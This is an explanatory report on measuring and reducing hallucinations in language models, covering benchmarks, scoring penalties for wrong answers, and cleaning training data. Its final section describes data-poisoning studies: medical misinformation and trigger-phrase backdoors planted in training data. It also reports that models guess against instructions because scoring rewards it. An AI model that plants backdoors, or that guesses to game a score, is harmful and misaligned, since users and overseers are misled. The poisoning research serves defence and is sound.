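# Reducing hallucinations in deployed language models: data cleansing, source exclusion and abstention

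## What hallucinations are and where a firm can act

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to how probable it is given the text so far. This method produces fluent answers on almost any subject, but some of them are false. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, such as a wrong date of birth or a refund period that appears nowhere in the company's terms. Hallucinations are hard to detect because they read just like correct statements. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, cites examples in medicine and law that even experts struggle to spot.

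Hallucinations are much less frequent than in early models, but current products still produce them. What a firm can do about them depends on its role. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it into a product. OpenAI does both for ChatGPT. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on OpenAI's model is only a deployer, so it cannot change most of what the developer can.

### Contradicting the supplied text and contradicting the world

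Some hallucinations, called intrinsic, contradict the text the model was given. In an example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a news article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says the regulator rejected it. Anyone with the article can catch this error. Other hallucinations contradict facts about the world. These are usually called extrinsic, although authors use that term in different senses. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that named Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal, when his mother was Dulce of Barcelona. Nothing in the question reveals the mistake, so a checker needs an outside reference.

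A model can hallucinate even when its answer is factually correct, if the answer contradicts the document it was asked about. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, gives the example of a user who supplies a document in which the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, then asks where they took place according to the document. A model that answers "Paris" has hallucinated, because the question was about the document. The grounded answer is "Mars", where "grounded" means that the supplied documents support every claim in the answer.

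Bang and colleagues also describe a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which answers "Tokyo" when asked where the latest Summer Games were held. That answer was false by late 2024, but it agreed with the training data, so they do not call it a hallucination. They reserve the word for conflicts with the training data or the supplied text, and treat truth about the world as a separate problem, which they call factuality. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) instead counts any conflict with established knowledge as a hallucination. In tasks such as summarising, it also counts true additions that the source text does not support.

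The broader usage suits a firm better, since a stale answer misleads a customer as surely as an invented one. But Bang and colleagues have a practical reason for separating the two, because a model can avoid inventing an answer by declining, without any added knowledge, while fixing a stale answer requires newer information. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the definition of hallucination affects what a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) measures, so the published hallucination rates of two products may not be comparable.

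When a source document conflicts with the facts, the firm has to decide which its product should follow. Software that extracts terms from contracts should report the contract's wording even where it looks odd, but a health information service should not repeat false claims from a leaflet.

### How a model becomes a product

Every countermeasure acts on some stage of building or using a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes these stages. Developers first gather a huge amount of text from across the internet, then filter out harmful material and delete duplicates.

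In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in this collection. When a prediction is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a set of weights rather than a searchable archive, so a developer cannot look up and delete a false statement in the model as one would a row in a database.

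Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and rewards it for answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for answers that pass an automatic check. This stage strongly influences whether the finished model, when asked for a date it has not learned, guesses or abstains.

Retrieval happens later, when somebody asks a question. The system searches a collection of documents or the web, copies the passages that match best, and gives them to the model with the question and the deployer's instructions. The model uses this material to write its answer, and its weights do not change. A corrected document can therefore take effect with the next question, while a correction to the training data has no effect until the developer trains the model again.

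The model is one component of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters. Different firms may handle different stages, as when one company's customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model. After release, the firms collect feedback and make corrections, often by giving the model access to a database of recent facts.

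### Four causes

Large text collections contain errors, and models reproduce some of them. Ravichander and colleagues gave models programming questions and collected the names of software packages in their answers that were not in Python's public index. They then searched for those names in large training collections. They found 38% of the names that the open model OLMo had used and 72% (21 of 29) of those that Llama-3-70B had used. Only OLMo's developer had disclosed its training data, so for the other models they searched public collections as stand-ins. Many of the names were legitimate in their original context, where they referred to private modules, discontinued packages or functions within other packages, so a filter that looks for false statements would not remove them.

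False material can also arrive through retrieval. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears with search results, presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers (Shao, 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?*). Excluding that page from the search would have prevented the answer without changing the model.

Language models tend to hallucinate facts that appear rarely or never in their training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A birthday can't be inferred from other facts about a person, so a model can reproduce one only if the training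 data contain it. Most people's birthdays appear there once, perhaps in an obituary, or never. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears often. Cleaning the data does not remove this cause of hallucination, since Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining leads to errors on rarely seen facts even when the data contain no falsehoods.

Some errors occur because a model represents the task badly. Models process text in chunks called tokens, which are usually longer than a letter. The word DEEPSEEK may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other assistants answered as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in steps, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume,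 better data would not have fixed the error.

Invented references may be a more harmful example. Publications appear repeatedly on personal pages, in catalogues and in other papers, so rarity does not explain why models invent references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that poor representation could be the cause, and notes that a neural network is less reliable here than a plain database of titles.

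Most of the influential tests of language models give a declined question the same zero as a wrong answer, which favours models that guess. In November 2025 the same researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none declined or asked for context.

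These causes combine. Thin data explain why DeepSeek-V3 did not know the birthday, and the scoring helps to explain why it gave one anyway, against its instructions. A firm cannot tell from a wrong answer alone what caused it. For each model, Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 cases in which it had named the wrong university for a US senator. These look like rare facts, but for the Llama models the correct university was commonly present in the collection that the researchers searched, and in those cases adding it to the training data would have been wasted work.

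### Which measures reach which cause

Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), writing from the Canadian bank CIBC, hold in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* that they cannot be eliminated completely. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that a system with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined everything else. They are right, but few firms would want to sell such a system because its coverage, the share of questions it answers, would be tiny. The practical problem is to reduce false answers without giving up too many correct ones, and the available methods differ by cause and by role.

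| Cause | What the developer can change | What the deployer can change |
|---|---|---|
| False material in the data | Clean the training data; correct common misconceptions in post-training | Clean its own documents; exclude unreliable sources from retrieval; check answers against a trusted reference |
| Facts the data barely contain | Train the model to decline | Supply the facts through retrieval; instruct the model to decline; withhold answers that fall below a set level of confidence |
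| Tasks the model represents badly | Train the model to reason in steps; build in tools | Choose a reasoning model; hand the task to a calculator, a program or a database |
| Scoring that rewards guessing | Change the scoring of tests and the rewards in post-training | Choose models by tests that count wrong answers separately; state in the instructions what a wrong answer costs |

A deployer usually controls only documents, search settings, instructions and checks on the output. If the model learned a falsehood in pretraining, the deployer can override it with a retrieved document or catch it in the output, but the falsehood stays in the weights. What else the deployer can do depends on the licence and the supplier. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, the deployer can train the model further itself and read the probability the model assigned to each word. Pesaranghader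 and Li point out that with a closed model, the deployer is limited to the tuning, retrieval and settings the provider offers. If the provider does not expose the full probabilities, the deployer must estimate the model's uncertainty by generating several answers to the same question.

Pesaranghader and Li argue that firms should identify the cause of an error before choosing a remedy, because a generic fix for the wrong cause is wasted. In one of their examples, a loan agreement has an effective date of March 15, 2024, but a model extracts January 1, 2024. Auditing the firm's archive would not help, because the document is correct and the model has it. The model has filled in a date that looks typical of such agreements instead of using the one on the page.

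Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 unsupported statements from summaries by the better models in their test. They attributed 83% of them to this kind of failure, mishandling of the supplied text, and 17% to facts brought in from outside. The models are now old, and only about 3% of the statements in summaries by GPT-4, one of the strongest, were unsupported. The finding still suggests that a good first step for a deployer is to look at the passages the model received. If the right passage was among them, cleaner documents will not help, but clearer instructions, a check of the answer against the passage, or a different model might.

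Confidence checks can fail in a similar way. A common version asks the model the same question several times and withholds the answer if the results disagree. This would have worked on the birthday question, where three attempts produced three dates, but it misses a falsehood the model has learned firmly, because the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models and found confident errors at rates of 9% to 43%, even on questions that the models answered correctly under a different prompt. Remedies that did well on average failed disproportionately on these errors. The paper puts learned falsehoods in a separate category, where the model lacks the correct answer and may have memorised a wrong one. The distinction hardly matters for a confidence check, because both kinds of error look like well-founded answers.

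A deployer who reacts by requiring the model to be more confident before it answers will probably make things worse. The system will start to decline questions it would have answered correctly (over-abstention) and will still repeat errors it has learned firmly. Only a comparison with something outside the model catches those errors. Pesaranghader and Li give the example of a model that gives the Bank of Canada's policy rate as 4.25% when the central bank's latest data show 5.00%. If the model has learned the old figure well, asking again will produce the same answer, but looking up the rate will expose the error.

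## Measuring wrong answers, right answers and refusals

A language model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or decline to answer. A firm should count all three outcomes before it changes anything, because most methods of reducing hallucination also remove some right answers, and a single figure doesn't show both effects.

SimpleQA is a widely used test of 4,326 short factual questions, including one about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. For their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran it on two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini. The last three rows of this table can be calculated from the first three.

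| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 57% | 79% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |

People call all three calculated figures a "hallucination rate". Wrong answers as a share of all questions show a firm how often its customers will receive a falsehood. Wrong answers as a share of answered questions show customers how far to trust an answer. Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly show how often the model makes something up when it lacks the answer. o4-mini nearly always did so, while GPT-5-mini usually declined. A supplier could truthfully put GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate at 21%, 25% or 57%, so a buyer has to ask which denominator was used.

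Separate runs can give different results even with the same denominator. In a September 2025 OpenAI article, Kalai and colleagues reported that the reasoning version of GPT-5-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly, answered 26% incorrectly and declined 52%. The later run produced fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. A firm that compares its own system with a published figure may be measuring a difference in settings.

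### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. On this measure, o4-mini leads by 20.6% to 16.0%, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. Declining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess with probability *p* of being right gains *p* points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday, with its 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues proved more generally that declining is never the best response under such scoring, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

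A review of ten influential tests from four leaderboards found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench uses a grading model and a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a reply that does not help the user, but 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an honest "I don't know" may score below a hallucination. Developers use these test scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a preference for guessing can carry over into the products they release.

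o4-mini's lead came from guessing more rather than knowing more. When the researchers repeated the test and told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. The figures for o4-mini hardly changed, at 20.2% right and 79.3% wrong.

In the repeat, GPT-5-mini answered an extra 61.7% of the questions, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones. If its other answers stayed about the same, roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right, so declining was justified for most of these questions. A deployer can run the same test on its own product by asking the declined questions again with an instruction to guess and counting the right answers. This count measures over-abstention, which few published benchmarks report.

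### What an error costs

A better score subtracts something for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a declined question 0, and a wrong answer cost *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) from answering. This exceeds zero, the score for declining, only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, *t*. With no penalty, *t* is 0, so the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 3 gives 75%, and 9 gives 90%.

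To find *L*, a firm has to compare the effects of right and wrong answers with the effect of declining to answer. Suppose a bank's customers telephone whenever its assistant declines. If a right answer saves a £5 call and a wrong one costs £45 in complaints and compensation, *L* is 9, and the assistant should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. The penalty can vary between questions. Kalai and colleagues contrast inventing a meaning for an acronym with misstating a lift's capacity limit, and overstating that limit is worse than understating it.

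The same rule can instead reward declining, with 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for no answer and 0 for an error. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives the penalty version. With *t* at 0.75, scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their experiment because they found it easier to explain.

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, GPT-5-mini scores 16.0 − 20.8*L* per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini scores 20.6 − 76.8*L*. The two are equal when *L* is about 0.08, so o4-mini is the better choice only if the penalty for an error is less than about a twelfth of the credit for a right answer. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2. A system that always declined would score zero, so neither model should answer such questions from memory at that penalty.

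### An experiment with stated and unstated rules

If scoring models by accuracy rewards guessing, it should also discourage developers from adopting methods that reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on four of the strongest models then available, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In their consistency check, the model answered each question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did not, the system declined to answer.

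The researchers tested the models with the question alone and with the scoring rule added, which expressed penalties of 0, 1, 3 or 9 as rewards for declining. The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty (accuracy) | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
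| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Where the rule was unstated, the check removed between two and four wrong answers for each right answer lost. The share of wrong answers, which is the gap between the first two columns of scores, fell from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. But the check also lowered the accuracy of every model, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who competes on accuracy would leave it out.

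A penalty of 1 was enough to make the check worthwhile, even when the models did not know about the penalty. Stating the rule also changed how the models answered. GPT-5 without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when it knew the penalty, and Grok 4 rose from 0.02 to 0.22. All the models declined to answer more often as the stated threshold increased.

The gains of one or two points under a stated rule with no penalty for wrong answers are weaker evidence. Declining makes no sense under that rule, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The gains therefore do not show that a system that declines can also be more accurate.

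The results for higher penalties matter most to a firm that sells advice. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though they had been told the rule, so they would have done better by declining every question. The check improved these scores too, but two samples may not be enough when the penalty for errors is high. With a penalty of 3, the answers Gemini 3 Pro gave when it had not been told the rule score about −0.13 without the check and 0.34 with it. With a penalty of 9, even the checked answers score about −0.2.

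The differences in the table are all statistically significant. The models ran on default settings at unequal cost, so the experiment is a poor guide to which of the four is best. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users seldom say how serious an error would be for them. A deployer can specify this for them in the system's instructions, and other studies have tested how well models follow such thresholds.

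### What current benchmarks measure

SimpleQA is now nearly useless for evaluating products that can search the web. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search, and an estimated 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are faulty. Two newer tests leave more room for scores to improve, and they measure quite different things.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests what a model knows without tools. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number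 of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, including those answered partly right. In the original paper, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By autumn 2026, the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra at 44.

The most accurate model is often not the one with the lowest hallucination rate. In a spring 2026 snapshot, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. On the later leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that small can answer few questions correctly, so it must have declined most of them to reach 1%, and its hallucination rate alone is not a good reason to choose it.

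In October 2026 the company removed the questions that had become too easy and cut the test to 3,000. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, because the hallucination rate depends on the questions as well as the model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on the old questions. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Argon on the new ones.

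Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' current ranking, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The shares of wrong answers below are approximate because they are derived from the published scores and rates. The scores at penalties of 3 and 9 are also approximate.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
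|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4.6% | 37% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2.1% | 50% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead when the penalty for an error equals the credit for a right answer. At a penalty of 3 the models are level, and at 9 the order is reversed. The bank in the earlier example would do best with Argon, even though its share of right answers is 31 points lower, but only if the bank's customers asked questions like these and the assistant had no documents to consult. Telling Fable 5.2 about the penalty might also change its answers.

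HalluHard measures how well models support what they write in longer conversations. Fan and colleagues prepared 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. An automated grader extracts individual claims, fetches the cited sources in full, and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For programming questions, where citations are rare, the rate is the share of replies that contain an invented package, import or function.

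The lowest failure rate was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, compared with 60.0% without it. Search lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. Search mainly improved the references. On the research questions, Opus 4.5 cited missing or wrong sources for 38.6% of its claims without search and 7.0% with it. Even with search, 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's went beyond what the source supported. On the legal questions, search did not help GPT-5.2, which failed on 33.5% without it and 35.6% with it.

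These models are several releases old, so their hallucination rates are a poor guide to current products. The pattern is still worth testing for, because a citation that opens correctly looks like proof to a customer. HalluHard divides by the number of claims the model made, so declined questions don't affect the rate. A firm that used this rate alone could not tell a careful system from an unhelpful one.

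### Building a test from a firm's own queries

Public tests can help a firm draw up a shortlist, but the firm can learn how its product will behave only by testing it on its own questions. The best source of these is a random sample of real queries with personal data removed or, before launch, questions from the call centre or the search box. Somebody who knows the subject then writes a reference answer for each question and records its source document and the date. The test should run on the complete product, with its instructions, retrieval and settings, because a change to any of these can change the number of wrong answers, right answers and refusals.

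The firm should keep the questions private, so that no developer trains on them, and reserve some that its own staff never use for tuning. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private parts of its new test and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so the published questions do not appear to have leaked into training. A firm that adjusts its instructions against the same 200 questions for a month can still fit the instructions to those questions, and its score will then overstate how well the system handles others.

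Some of the questions should have no answer that the system could know. The firm should report these separately, because declining is the correct outcome and including them with the rest would make a system that declines too much look good. Questions about made-up products and policies are easy to write, but systems can spot them too easily. In a side experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about fictitious artworks and papers as well as real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline questions about the fictitious items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones, perhaps because traces of the obscure items had appeared in their training data. A test for a bank should therefore include real products that its documents barely mention, and questions that lack a necessary detail, such as the customer's country.

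**Sample size.** If a share *p* of *n* sampled questions is answered incorrectly, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*. For an error rate of 10%, that is 6 percentage points with 100 questions, 3 with 400 and 2 with 1,000. The formula is unreliable for rare errors, so the Wilson interval, which most statistics software offers, is better in those cases. For 2 errors in 100 questions, it runs from 0.6% to 7%. If 300 questions produce no errors, the true rate could still be 1%.

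The *n* reported with a rate must be the number of cases in its denominator. If a system answers only 37% of 400 questions, as GPT-5-mini might, its error rate among answers is based on about 148 cases. Several claims from one conversation also provide less information than the same number from separate conversations. Fan and colleagues checked up to 1,500 claims per subject, but these came from 100 conversations, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later.

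Comparing two versions of a system takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because differences in difficulty cancel out. The firm looks only at questions whose outcome changed and tests whether more of them improved than chance would explain. Kalai and colleagues compared their results this way, which is why a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 for GPT-5 could be statistically significant.

**Repeated runs.** The same system can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff assessed by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many reliable answers, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the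 more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model abandoned a previously coherent answer.

A single run will miss many such errors. If a system gets a question wrong one time in five, it has an 80% chance of passing one run, a 33% chance of passing all of five runs, and an 11% chance of passing all of ten. Repeats matter most for questions where one error would be serious. A larger sample is still needed, since five answers to one question reveal little about other questions.

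The firm should report both the average share of wrong answers and the share of questions with at least one wrong answer across, say, five runs. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs AA-Omniscience only once, and the test's 3,000 questions average out much of the noise. On a data-analysis test with 80 tasks, it makes five attempts at each task and counts the task as passed only if all five succeed. A system with a 90% chance of success on each attempt, independent of the others, would pass about 59% of the tasks.

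**Automated graders.** Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most firms will use a language model to sort them into right, wrong and declined. Its instructions need to cover how to classify difficult cases, such as a correct answer with one false detail, a guess marked as a guess, or a request for more information. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work run by Artificial Analysis, gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. That rule seems sensible for contracts and medical advice, but perhaps too harsh for a shopping assistant.

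People then have to check the grader. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, which took about ten hours. The two agreed on whether a source supported a claim 92.5% of the time. The automated grader agreed with their consensus 87.9% of the time, and an older grader that reads only search snippets did so 81.8% of the time. With that much disagreement, a difference of two or three points between products could come from the grader.

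Overall agreement can also mislead when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. The measured error rate will be 9.25%, and about half of the flagged answers will be correct. The firm should have people label a random sample of answers that the grader passed, as well as some that it flagged, to estimate the grader's catch rate and false-alarm rate. It can then correct the measured error rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which here gives (9.25 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 5%.

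A grader may also favour answers from its own model family. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses graders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for some of its tests. It always assigns each check to the same grader so that results stay comparable. A firm that replaces its grader should regrade the old answers before comparing them with new ones.

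## Cleaning the data a model is trained on

Once a firm has measured its errors, the earliest place it can reduce them is the training data. Cleaning that data is mostly the developer's job, but a deployer that trains an open-weight model further can apply the same checks to the examples it adds.

The steps that need the least compute run first, so that the more demanding ones have less text to process. Every step also removes some true material. The developer can estimate how much by keeping what each step removes and having people read a random sample.

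### Choosing sources

A web crawl collects satire, scams and abandoned pages along with reference works. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites research that found 2–3% demonstrably false claims in common web collections. The developer first decides which collections to include and how much weight to give each, meaning how often the model sees its text during training. The developer should also record the address, publisher and collection date of every document, so that it can remove all of a source's pages before the next training run if the source proves unreliable.

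In *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models*, Ferentinos, Tubiana and three other online safety specialists (2026) suggest giving authoritative sources extra weight on sensitive topics. They would keep information about a financial scam, with its context, but cut heavy repetition of the scam itself. They also warn about "data voids", subjects with so little written about them that a hostile group can easily become the leading source. One warning sign is that only little-known sites discuss a topic at length.

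Strict selection excludes facts that appear only in minor sources. A local newspaper may be the only source for someone's date of birth, and a model that has never seen the date may invent one. Hand-picking sources also may not produce the best model. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes the 2023 RefinedWeb project, in which models trained on heavily filtered and deduplicated web text could outperform models trained on curated collections. That result concerns general performance and provides little evidence about hallucination.

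### Removing duplicates

The web is full of copied text, such as press releases, licence terms and reposted articles. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, who measured exact duplication at about 7% in C4, a large web collection, and 19% in RealNews, a collection of news articles.

Software finds exact copies by computing a short fingerprint of each document or passage, since identical texts have identical fingerprints. It finds near copies by cutting each document into short overlapping runs of words, fingerprinting those, and comparing a small selection of the fingerprints between documents. If two documents share most of the selected fingerprints, the software keeps only one of the documents. Neither method finds articles that give the same information in different words. According to *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), such pairs matter more as models improve,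 because a capable model learns nearly the same thing from both.

The evidence for deduplication is strong, but most of it concerns memorisation. Lee and colleagues found that removing repeated passages made models reproduce training text word for word about a tenth as often. *Merlin* cites a 2024 study in which near copies contributed about 80% as much to memorisation as exact copies.

The link between deduplication and hallucination is less direct. If a thousand sites copy a false claim, deduplication cuts the thousand copies to one. It does the same to true statements. If three newspapers print the same obituary, only one copy remains, and the date of birth appears in the training data only once.

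### Filtering for quality and falsehood

Simple rules remove pages that consist of broken text, keyword lists or repeated lines. A small model then scores the remaining pages for quality, and the developer drops those below a cut-off. These scores depend heavily on style, so a well-written hoax can pass and a badly formatted table of correct figures can fail.

Filtering out false claims requires comparing text with a reliable source. Ferentinos and colleagues suggest checking claims about sub-Saharan Africa against the work of local fact-checkers such as Africa Check. They also suggest removing medical pages that mostly cite low-impact journals, or giving them less weight. The second rule is easy to automate, but it would also remove sound research from small fields and from countries whose journals get few citations.

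Automatic checkers easily misread context. They can flag a page that debunks a myth because it states the myth, or a page from 2019 that was correct when it was written. Adding the date to an old page's text is often better than deleting the page.

Because most claims are true, even a checker with a low false-alarm rate flags many true ones, as automated graders do. If 2.5% of claims are false, a checker that catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, like the grader in the earlier example, removes about two true claims for every false one. The developer can use such a filter only on subjects where an error is dangerous, or give flagged pages less weight instead of deleting them.

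There is little direct evidence that filtering the pretraining data lowers the measured rate of hallucination. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes a significant decrease in hallucination to curated, textbook-style data. A proper test would require training the same large model twice, with and without the filter, which is very expensive. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, is much cheaper to test.

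*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared fine-tuning on documents written by people with fine-tuning on model-generated text. The researchers used several methods to remove incorrect claims from both kinds of text and measured how often the resulting models hallucinated. They concluded that models' internal beliefs can improve factuality. It may therefore be useful to filter claims by whether the model already believes them, and not only by whether they are true.

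Developers can also correct labels instead of deleting text. In post-training, they often show a model pairs of answers with one marked as better, and the people or programs that mark them sometimes prefer a fluent falsehood. Chaduvula (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, describes a method that swaps the labels wherever the preferred answer is the less factual one. With this method, the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, and six other open models also improved. But the method also added invented false answers to the training pairs and put more emphasis on pairs whose answers clearly differed in correctness, so the fall can't be attributed to the corrected labels alone.

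### Tracing planted material

Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can try to get false text into a training collection. PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack on the Pile, a widely used public training collection. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they generated 150,000 medical articles containing misinformation within 24 hours. They replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 of these articles, and harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%.

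Standard tests did not detect this modest rise. TechSpot reports that the corrupted models did about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks, and that neither better prompts nor further training on instructions repaired them. Checking the output worked better. The researchers' program picked out medical terms in an answer and compared the statements with a database of verified medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, according to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*.

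In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger collection of training text dilutes planted documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, or weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 planted documents, each made up of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if a model wrote normally until it met the trigger and produced gibberish afterwards.

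The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a different model to switch from English to German, and when they planted examples in fine-tuning data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

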